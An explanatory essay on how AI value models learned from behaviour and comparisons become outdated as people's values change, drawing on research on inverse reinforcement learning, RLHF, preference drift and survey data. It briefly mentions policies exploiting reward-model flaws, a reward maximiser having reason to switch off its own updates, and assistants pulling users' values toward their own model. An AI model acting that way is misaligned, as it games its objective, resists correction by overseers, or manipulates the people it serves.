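# Keeping AI value models up to date with new human behavioural data

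## How AI systems learn values from behaviour, and why the result ages

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some representation of what those people want, and programmers can seldom write one by hand. A win at chess is easy to score, but as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is much less clear what score would train a robot to clean a table. So developers record people doing a task, or ask people which of two results is better, and fit a model to the records. The result is a value model, the part of the AI system that represents what people want. It can be a separate scoring function, a written profile of one user, or dispositions that training has built into the system itself.

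All of this evidence comes from a particular period. A model of the choices people made in 2023 describes people as they were in 2023, and it will keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the problems that supporters of preference-based alignment already admit. Carroll and colleagues object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that the standard methods still treat preferences as fixed.

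### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of a person carrying out a task. A reward function gives every action in every situation a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function, and the system finds by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), reversed the problem by asking which reward function would have produced the observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour serves the person's ends well. The algorithm takes a list of situations and the actions people chose in them, then searches for rewards that make those actions the best, or at least likely. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route-preference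 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

More than one set of values can always explain the same behaviour. If someone walks from place A to place B, she may like B or dislike A, and the walk fits both explanations equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives this example and notes that most earlier methods assume a reward function that stays constant over time. Without that assumption the ambiguity gets worse, because it can arise at every time step. The paper presents an algorithm that exactly finds the reward history with the fewest switches that still explains the behaviour, though the tests covered only small simulated grid worlds.

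Mistaken beliefs cause a different sort of trouble. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what data the method needs, has the case of a traveller who takes the long road because she has never heard of the shortcut. An algorithm that assumes she knew about it will credit the long road with some attraction it doesn't have. (And on the day she hears of the shortcut her behaviour will change, although her values have not.)

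### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models also use demonstrations, which are example answers written by people, but these are expensive to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) observes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. It also calls training on a fixed set of demonstrations "inherently static", since the model does not follow later changes in what users want unless somebody retrains it. Comparisons are cheaper to collect, but a fixed set of them has the same limitation.

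The use of comparisons in deep learning goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) asked people to choose between short segments of a system's behaviour and learned a reward function from the choices. For language models, the reward model is usually itself a language model. Developers take off its final output layer and put on one that produces a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices they mostly use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

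P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. This function turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, a large positive difference gives nearly one, and a large negative difference gives nearly zero. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both answers' rewards doesn't change the probability.

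Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the model can make them. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, this moves the predicted chances towards the win rates in the data. If 80% of the recorded choices between A and B went to A, a flexible enough model ends up predicting an 80% chance of A. The records usually come from many people, and training fits one score to all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading that score as a neutral "human preference", because it depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers. The score also depends on when the developers sampled those people.

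The developers then train the policy to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference policy, which is typically the same language model before this stage of training. The penalty is needed because reward models have flaws, and a policy trained only to maximise the score will learn to exploit them.

Direct preference optimisation does the same job without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the penalised goal just described. The best possible policy gives each answer its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

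r(answer) = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their scores. The remaining expression depends only on the two models' probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found the method at least as good as the reinforcement learning it replaced. However, it complicates keeping values current, because the value model is now part of the policy. A developer who finds that it is out of date has no separate scoring function to replace and has to train the policy further.

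### A preference that reverses

Suppose an assistant offers a woman two drafts of a work email, one brisk (A) and one chatty (B). At first she leans towards brisk, with a reward difference of +1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, that she picks the brisk draft. Then she changes jobs and comes to care more about warmth than speed. The reward difference is now −1, and the probability falls to 27%.

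In a dataset with equal amounts of data from both periods, the brisk draft wins 73% of the earlier choices and 27% of the later ones, which makes 50% overall. A single reward model fitted to all of this data gives both drafts the same reward, because only a reward difference of zero yields 50%. The model therefore represents her as indifferent, although she had a clear preference in each period.

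Assuming equal amounts of old and new data is also optimistic. A developer is more likely to have much more old data than new. With 10,000 comparisons from before the change and 1,000 from after it, the brisk draft wins about 69% of the total, and the fitted difference is +0.80, so the new data have hardly changed it. Unless training gives older data less weight, the difference will not turn negative until the new comparisons outnumber the old.

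Optimising the policy then exaggerates any remaining error. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy produces the two drafts equally often, the formula for the best policy turns a reward difference of +1 into odds of e^10, or roughly 22,000, to one in favour of the brisk draft. A woman who would now choose the chatty draft 73% of the time almost always gets the brisk one. The 1,000 new comparisons lower the odds to a little under 3,000 to one, a change she would never notice. Where the reward model has learned to score the drafts equally, the odds are those of the reference policy, so an even older round of training determines which draft she gets.

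### Three reasons why a value model ages

A model of someone's values becomes outdated when those values change. If someone gives up meat after their meal planner has learned from three years of roast dinners, the planner still has an accurate model of their old preferences, but more data from those years won't help it learn the new ones. *Data for IRL* points out that inverse reinforcement learning can only recover the reward function that generated the observations, so learning current values requires current demonstrations. The AI system itself may cause some of these changes, which raises further problems.

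A population's values can also change without anyone changing their mind, because people leave and others replace them. Suppose that in a block of 100 flats, 70 households want quiet after ten in the evening and 30 don't. Over five years, half of each group moves out, and only 10 of the 50 households that replace them want the quiet hours. The block now has 45 households in favour and 55 against. In a reward model fitted to one choice per household, the reward for quiet hours would fall from +0.85 to −0.20. Over long periods, the whole population is replaced. *Data for IRL* asks how happy people today would be with a powerful AI that acted on the values of 1522, and everyone who held those values then has since died.

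The remaining reason is that people face new situations that the old data never covered. Suppose a driver whose navigation system has learned her taste in routes buys an electric car. She cares about time, scenery and hills as much as she did before, so her old data are still accurate. But no recorded trip shows how long a detour she would accept to reach a charger, or whether she would rather wait at a busy one near a café than drive on to an empty one in a car park.

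The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning starts to matter when the situation changes. In the earlier example of the walker who left A for B, a model that says she likes B and a model that says she dislikes A predict the same walk, as long as A and B are the only places. If a third place, C, opens, the predictions differ, because someone who merely dislikes A might be content with C, while someone who loves B will walk past it. More generally, Rawat and Rust explain that reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment responds differently to people's actions. They also report a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues, who proved that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. A new situation that exposes the gaps in a value model is therefore also a good place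 to collect data.

How much weight new situations deserve is open to dispute. *Data for IRL* holds that values depend heavily on context, so a debate about nuclear disarmament reveals little about how people weigh freedom against safety in a pandemic. But the paper says its conclusions about data requirements come from armchair reasoning, and a reader who commented on it doubted that context was a crucial obstacle. He thought it much harder to learn from people who plan badly or hold false beliefs. He may well be right that this is harder, but new situations still create a need for data even when people plan well, as when a navigation system has to serve a driver who has bought an electric car.

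The three cases need different repairs. The meal planner needs new choices from the same person, and the block of flats needs a new sample of residents. The navigation system can keep everything it has, provided somebody asks the driver about chargers.

### Where the idea of continued value learning came from

Most proposals for machines that would work out human values for themselves appeared between 2004 and 2010, according to *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. Dewey (2011) made the idea specific in *Learning What to Value*. His agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and revises the probabilities as it interacts with the world. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value across the pool.

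The computer scientist Stuart Russell built a programme for AI as a whole around this uncertainty. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), describes a game between a human and a robot in which both earn the human's reward but only the human knows at the start what it is. The robot therefore has to learn during the game, and the human has a reason to teach it. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that his approach differs from the usual one mainly because machines keep receiving information about people's preferences while they are running. A machine that expects to learn more about what people want also has reason to defer to them, and even to let them switch it off.

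Uncertainty alone does not keep a value model current. In the basic version of the game, the human's reward is unknown but fixed, and a machine that assumes a fixed reward gets more and more certain of it. Suppose the email assistant allows for two possibilities, a difference of +1 or of −1, and begins with even odds. Every brisk draft the woman picks multiplies the odds on +1 by about 2.7, and every chatty one divides them by the same amount. After 100 choices at her old rate, 73 brisk and 27 chatty, the odds on +1 are about 10^20 to one. When her preference reverses, it takes roughly another 100 choices to bring the odds back to even. A machine that allowed for change could recover much sooner. Russell names the "plasticity of human preferences" as an open problem, including how to decide for someone whose preferences change.

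In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah examined the idea of learning, from human behaviour, one utility function good enough for an AI system to maximise from then on. A commenter objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent function to find. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is "doomed".

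Shah's posts of January 2019 on human-AI interaction considered the alternative of continuing to ask people what they want. He compared a utility function learned only once to a car that must drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, with every turn of the wheel worked out in advance. Engineers avoid that problem with feedback. For an AI system, the feedback would be new data about what people want, which would let it adjust to changes in human values as a driver adjusts to wind and traffic. Shah acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people are still finding out what they want. The simplest design, in which the system always maximises its latest estimate of the reward, also has a flaw. Any future revision is a loss under that estimate, so a capable enough system would have a reason to switch off its own updates.

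## Deciding whether new data are needed

New demonstrations and comparisons cost money and take up people's time, so they are worth collecting only if values change fast enough to matter and nothing cheaper would reveal the change. A driver can watch the road for free, so the analogy with a car wrongly suggests that an AI system should never stop gathering data about what people want.

### Mistakes after an unnoticed change

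Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) give the most direct argument for continued collection in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. They consider an assistant that carries out T tasks for one user, whose preferences stay constant for long stretches and switch at most K times. Each task has one best action given the user's current preferences, and any other action counts as a mistake. They prove that an assistant that never learns from corrections given after it acts makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, while one that updates its record after the first mistake following each switch makes at most K mistakes, however long it stays in use.

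The proof needs only a single switch between two actions. In this example, the user wants herbal tea before the switch and coffee afterwards, and the switch is equally likely to come at any of the T tasks. The requests and the drinks on the counter look the same whenever it comes, so the assistant's choices can't depend on the timing. The probability that the switch has happened by task t is t/T, so tea is wrong with probability t/T and coffee with probability 1 − t/T. Whichever drink the assistant brings, its chance of a mistake is at least the smaller of these two probabilities, which adds up to about T/4 over all the tasks.

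Without corrections, the assistant makes 250 mistakes over 1,000 tasks if it changes from tea to coffee halfway through, which it would have to do without any evidence. If it brings tea every time, it makes about 500 mistakes on average. With corrections, it makes one mistake, when it first brings tea after the user's switch. The user objects, and it brings coffee from then on.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. The lower bound of T/4 assumes that nothing else reveals the switch, but a real user who no longer wanted tea might mention it or start putting coffee on the shopping list. The proof also assumes that the assistant never asks, because it sees nothing unclear in the request. If it asked every 50 tasks whether the user still wanted tea, 20 questions would bring the expected number of mistakes down to about 25. So the assistant needs some information from after the switch, but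 it doesn't have to come from corrections. The upper bound of K assumes that every mistake brings a truthful correction from which the assistant can work out the right action. But people let small mistakes pass, and an objection may reflect only a passing mood.

Liang and colleagues also ran experiments, with language models playing the users. In one set of tests the assistant fetched and put away objects for 40 users in homes and offices, and in the other it shopped for 20 users. It first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the assistant learn again, and tested it a second time. In the household tests the new preferences were mostly the reverse of the old ones, so a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. These are the shares of test tasks that each version of the assistant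 got right:

| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tests, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than an assistant with no memory at all. Its notes left nothing unclear, so it stopped asking and kept following the old preferences. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 didn't help it. Its score after the change stayed at 35%, while the version that learned from corrections rose from 68% to 77%. In the shopping tests, however, questions alone brought the assistant to 56%, twice the score without memory, perhaps because each product has several features and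 the notes still had gaps to ask about.

The simulated users gave unusually helpful feedback. A typical correction stated outright that the user had preferred herbal tea but now preferred coffee. Few people explain themselves so fully to an assistant, and the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. The experiments are good evidence that a confident assistant can keep relying on old preferences, but weaker evidence about how quickly real users could correct it.

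### How far behind a learning system stays

Values often change more gradually than this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a user whose circumstances keep changing and an AI assistant that keeps learning from the user. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. Each is a point in a space with one axis per value. At every step,

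change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

The assistant's model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The user learns from experience and moves a fraction w of the way towards E. The user also moves a fraction α towards the assistant's model, because the assistant has some influence. (The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures influence.)

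Now let E move at a constant speed v. After a while the user and the assistant move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's model can only move at speed v if λ(V − M) equals v, so its lag behind the user is

V − M = v/λ

The user has to move at speed v as well, while the assistant pulls backwards with a force of α times this lag. Learning from experience must supply both, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. The user's lag behind conditions is therefore

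E − V = (1/w)(1 + α/λ)v

With the paper's default settings of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the assistant's model is 0.02 behind the user, or ten steps' worth of change. The assistant also doubles the user's lag behind conditions, from 0.04 to 0.08.

The user would have trouble noticing this. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when its model of them is wrong, but with their default settings, a gap of 0.02 still leaves usage at 99.8%. The gap, v/λ, doesn't depend on the assistant's influence, α, so an assistant with far more influence would seem just as accurate while holding the user back much further.

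Slower learning increases both lags. With λ = 0.01, the assistant is 0.2 behind the user and the user is 0.44 behind conditions. If the assistant stops learning, both lags grow for as long as conditions keep changing, because in the equations the user then follows conditions at only a third of their speed. At the default settings, though, the harm is slight. The paper scores how well a person's values suit conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the lag lowers the score from 0.997 to 0.987.

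Sudden changes do more damage. In simulations with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, the researchers shifted E abruptly by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had, and it became much slower where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Most of this delay disappeared when assistants learned faster. In a separate run with a shock of 1.5, users with α = 0.5 were still far from the new conditions when the run ended 120 steps later, and they kept using their assistants throughout. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly.

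The paper describes the strongly influenced users as trapped, which seems too strong because it also proves that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. With the default settings, its equations imply that 120 steps after a shock, about 37% of the displacement remains when influence is strong (α = 0.5) and about 6% when it is weak (α = 0.1). A longer run would have shown the strongly influenced users recovering too. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the 37% to about 5%, so frequent updates help slightly more here than weak influence.

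A more basic objection is that the model assumes there is always a best set of values, E, for a person to hold, and that experience leads people towards it. It is hard to say what E would be for someone wondering whether to give up meat. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their measure of utility can't distinguish a helpful change in norms from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull towards older values might protect people from a harmful change. Without E, little supports the claim that the assistant makes the user worse off. The formula v/λ still holds, because a model that learns at rate λ will trail a person's values by v/λ if they move at speed v for any reason. But a developer who wants to use it needs a realistic figure for v. The paper uses 0.002 per step, which isn't an estimate from data, and doesn't fix how long a step lasts.

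### An objective that leaves something out

Even if v were zero, a value model might need correcting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a person whose values never change but who can't write all of them down. In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, and they represent this by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designer has the system maximise revenue and engagement.

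Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. Moving resources from the second pair to the first raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the system continues. It ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than the original 18.

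Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits something the person cares about eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. A large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one of the omitted things must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. When both conditions hold, choosing more carefully what to include does not prevent this.

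Regular correction can keep the system's optimisation beneficial. At each interval, the person reviews the current state and names the attributes that now matter most to her, relative to the resources needed to increase them. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first, because they are scarce. Each short stretch of optimisation is then proven to leave her better off, until every attribute reaches 5. At that point no attribute matters more than another, and she should switch the system off. The proof requires that the system waste no resources and change the world slowly compared with the rate of correction. If it can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

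In the proof, the person can see the state of the world and knows her own priorities. The result therefore supports repeated correction in general, and an explicit instruction would work as well as a new demonstration. New behavioural data become useful when the designer hasn't realised that something is missing. For example, people leaving a site may be the first sign that its recommendations have become monotonous.

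A slightly wrong objective can also do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a learned reward function that gives a little credit to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying in the intermediate state brings a twentieth of the large reward continuously. A policy that maximises average reward therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Someone who learned to save money for retirement and then never retired would be making a similar mistake. Waiting for signs of value change would not reveal this error, because nobody's values have changed.

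### How fast values change

A population's values can change greatly over decades. The General Social Survey has tracked American attitudes since 1972, when more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked whether such shifts happen because people change their minds or because new generations replace old ones. They analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from 2006 to 2014, when the survey interviewed the same people three times over four years.

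Two interviews aren't enough, since a person who gives a different answer the second time may have changed her mind or may have answered carelessly. With three interviews, a researcher can check whether the new answer lasts. The sociologists fitted the formula

predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. If people have settled views and only waver around them, the first and second answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes in their answers last, the second answer is more informative and φ moves towards 1.

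Of the 183 items, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again at the third. Wavering alone would have produced about 129 such people, so roughly 18, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. That share was below 1% for most items and below 5% for all of them.

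Views on some subjects changed faster. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana also grew in those years, but mainly because younger people with different views were replacing older ones. On some questions, including general political outlook, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest φ of all, but this is less notable because the president changed in the middle of the study.

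The method can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant absorbs it, and errors in recording answers push φ towards 0.5. Four years is also a short time in an adult life. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), studies that follow people for longer increasingly find changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces much of the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. This seems right, and the amount matters to developers because a value model can ignore a change that is real but tiny.

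Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If support for a policy is 30 percentage points higher among people entering adulthood than among those who die, overall support rises by half a point a year. A reward model that is three years out of date would then be wrong by 1.5 points because of generational replacement, which is less than the usual margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people. On most long-standing moral and political questions, collecting a new sample every few months would mostly pick up sampling error.

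These findings have limits. The survey covered abortion, race and trust in banks, but not how chatty an email should be or how long a detour is worth taking for a charger, and tastes like these may well change faster. Liang and colleagues' experiments tested the opposite extreme, in which every user changed at once and most household preferences reversed. Real users of a personal assistant presumably fall somewhere between, and their changes are likely to cluster around events such as a new job or a first child. It would make more sense to ask them for new data after such an event than on a fixed date.

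### Cheaper ways to keep up

Developers can change what a system is meant to value by rewriting its principles, without collecting new data on people. OpenAI has done this with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which it first published in 2024 and has revised since. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies heavily on judgement, on the grounds that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation. Tomašev and colleagues think a document of this kind should, in principle, work better as circumstances change. This is plausible, because an instruction to serve what people value still applies after their values change, unlike a list of what they valued in 2023.

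Anyone can also read written principles and argue about them, and nobody has to let a company record their behaviour. The public can help write them too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a 2024 project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a model trained on principles drawn from public deliberation showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

A document of general principles has to serve everyone, and someone has to notice when a principle needs revising. In an extension of their equations, Tomašev and colleagues let a fixed set of developer-defined values pull on the assistant's model. If that pull is as strong as the pull of the user's own values, the model settles halfway between the two, and more data from the user will never bring it closer to the user's values. General principles also don't settle particular trade-offs. For example, a navigation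 system can't work out from "Respect people's time" whether a particular driver would accept six extra minutes for a coastal road.

An assistant can handle many personal changes immediately by following current instructions. The woman who now prefers warm emails can ask for a warmer draft, and the assistant can write it without a thousand comparisons or any retraining. The successful assistants in Liang and colleagues' experiments worked similarly, keeping written notes about each user and replacing a note when the user corrected them. This approach is hard to improve on for any preference that people can easily put into words.

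Relying on people's instructions works less well for things they don't think to mention. A user in a hurry may accept a brisk draft because it is good enough. Someone who has handed over a whole task, such as sorting the post, may never see the choices they would have corrected. Giving instructions also takes effort, and part of the appeal of an assistant is not having to give them all the time.

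Public writing provides a great deal of recent evidence at little extra cost, since developers train language models on it anyway. It is probably most useful for tracking large, much-discussed changes, such as the change in attitudes to gay marriage. It is least useful for learning about people who write little, or habits that nobody thinks worth writing about. Models may also fail to reproduce the variety of views in their training text. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the answers of a range of language models. Preference comparisons have sampling problems too. The same paper cites a finding that models trained on such comparisons had moved towards the opinions of liberal, better-paid and better-educated people. New comparisons from similar people would repeat this bias.

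The most ambitious alternative is to predict how values will change. ProgressGym, a benchmark that Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, contains text from the 13th to the 21st century and language models trained to represent the different centuries. It tests whether an alignment method can follow changing values, predict their next stage, and deal with humans and AI systems influencing each other. If values change steadily, a model that trails the user by v/λ could remove the lag by adding v/λ to its estimate.

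If a trend reverses, the same correction would push the model further in the wrong direction. Nine centuries also give only eight transitions to learn from, and for most of that time only a small minority of people could write. Even if a forecast is correct, it is unclear whether a system should act on values that people don't hold yet. Someone who will be a vegetarian in 2030 may still want meat now. The only way to check whether a forecast has come true is to collect new data.

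### When new behaviour is worth recording

New behavioural data add the most where people make trade-offs they can't easily describe. A driver may be unable to say how many minutes a quiet road is worth to her, but a few dozen of her trips would give a fair idea. New data also help when changes differ from person to person, because neither a public document nor a forecast for the whole population can capture those differences. They can also reveal a problem that nobody has thought to report.

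The change must also be able to affect what the system does. If the woman's preference for brisk emails fell from 73% to 60%, the brisk draft would still be the better single guess, so an assistant that offers only one draft, or offers both and chooses which to show first, would have little use for the new figure. The change would matter more if the assistant used the figure to set how often it writes warmly across hundreds of emails, or if the preference was starting to reverse.

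When there is doubt, a small sample can show whether a larger one is needed. The assistant could offer the woman both drafts on her next 20 emails. If her preference hasn't changed, the chance that she picks the chatty draft 11 or more times is under 1%. If it has reversed, the chance is about 98%. Twenty choices are enough to show that her 10,000 old comparisons no longer describe her, even though they are far too few to outweigh those comparisons in training.

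## Deciding which changes to follow

Suppose the woman picks the chatty draft for 14 of her next 20 emails. Her choices have drifted, meaning they differ from the ones on record. The drift may reflect a value change, which is a lasting change in what she cares about. It could also be noise, which is variation without any change in her values. Perhaps she had a bad week and clicked on whichever draft came first. An assistant that is updated on noise gets a little worse each time, so a developer needs to know how much people's answers vary when nothing in particular has happened to them.

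### How much answers vary in a week or two

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this using choices about kidney transplants. Each question described two invented patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

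Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

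This score doesn't depend on the order of the choices. Someone who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times is 50% stable, and so is someone who alternated between them, although only the first person appears to have changed her mind.

The researchers therefore also measured model stability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, had two models of the same person predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated

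model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that agree on 80% of pairs score 0.6 if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The score tended to fall as the time between two sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Sixty answers make for a rough model, and two rough models of the same person will disagree even if she never wavers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, estimated how much this matters in a smaller study with up to ten sessions per person. They simulated participants who applied a fixed list of rules every time. In one version the patient who had waited longer got the kidney, ties went to the patient with more elderly dependants, and so on down the list. Models trained on different sessions of these perfectly consistent participants agreed on only 89% of pairs, while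 models of real participants agreed on 80%. So more than half of the apparent change in real people could have come from fitting models to too few answers. (The correction is approximate, because real people's rules may be easier or harder to fit than that list.)

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Model | People | How their decisions developed |
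|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most features and kept changing their importance |

They then trained a small neural network on each person's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the last group than for the 147 in the first. When they instead fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together, the gap shrank to 5 points, but only because GPT-2 did worse for all four groups. Some of the 16-point gap exists because the researchers put people in the last group for giving inconsistent answers,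 which are hard to predict from any data.

The results over time are more useful to a developer. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the least stable group, error clearly rose with the number of questions since training in three cases out of four, and in the fourth the rise just missed statistical significance. The rises were small, at most a few percentage points by the paper's regression. But pure noise wouldn't produce any rise, since a coin toss next week is no harder to predict than one tomorrow. So something about the way these people made decisions was changing.

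However, the study only measured change over days. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. The participants were members of the public deciding hypothetical patient cases. The study gives developers an idea of the background variation to expect in hard choices, but it can't show how far anyone's values move over several years.

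### Why choices alone don't reveal the cause

The 196 people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have grown tired and attended only to what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers express a settled view and the system should learn from those. Someone could also have changed her mind between sessions, deciding that a patient's drinking is none of her business. All three would appear in the data as the same decline in the weight given to alcohol.

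Asking people questions can change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures give the same information. People also tend to think better of an option after choosing it and worse of the one they rejected, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A developer who keeps asking the woman about her emails may therefore give her a firmer preference than she had before.

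Carelessness seems to explain little of the wavering. In the larger of the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, when people were asked to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the hard comparisons, they also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones on one pair of patients. People wavered most where their own weights, inferred from all their answers, gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This is reassuring for developers, because a wrong guess in a near-tie matters little by the person's own standards.

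A different problem arises when the person is still learning the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies this with simulated demonstrators, since nobody knows a real demonstrator's true reward function. In its simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana. An expert picks the action that usually yields the fruit she prefers. A beginner's first choice is random and reveals nothing, but if she gets an apple and then repeats the action, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably doesn't. Her second choice is evidence of her preference even when the actions have no effect on which fruit appears, whereas an expert would know they have no effect and choose at random.

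An algorithm can use this information only if it models the demonstrator as learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an algorithm that assumed she was an expert had barely raised that figure. One that allowed for learning did much better, even when some details of its learning model were wrong. For a learner in the middle of the range tested, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most assumptions about how she learned. Inference also improved as the learner approached expert behaviour, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

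The driver with the new electric car is this kind of learner. In her first month, she may make long detours to chargers and later find that she didn't need to. A navigation system that treats those trips as an expert's choices will infer that she has stopped minding detours.

### A test with repeated questions

A developer can separate noise from slower change by asking people the same question twice in one session and again in a later session. If people contradict themselves more often between sessions than within one, something has changed, but equal rates give no sign of change.

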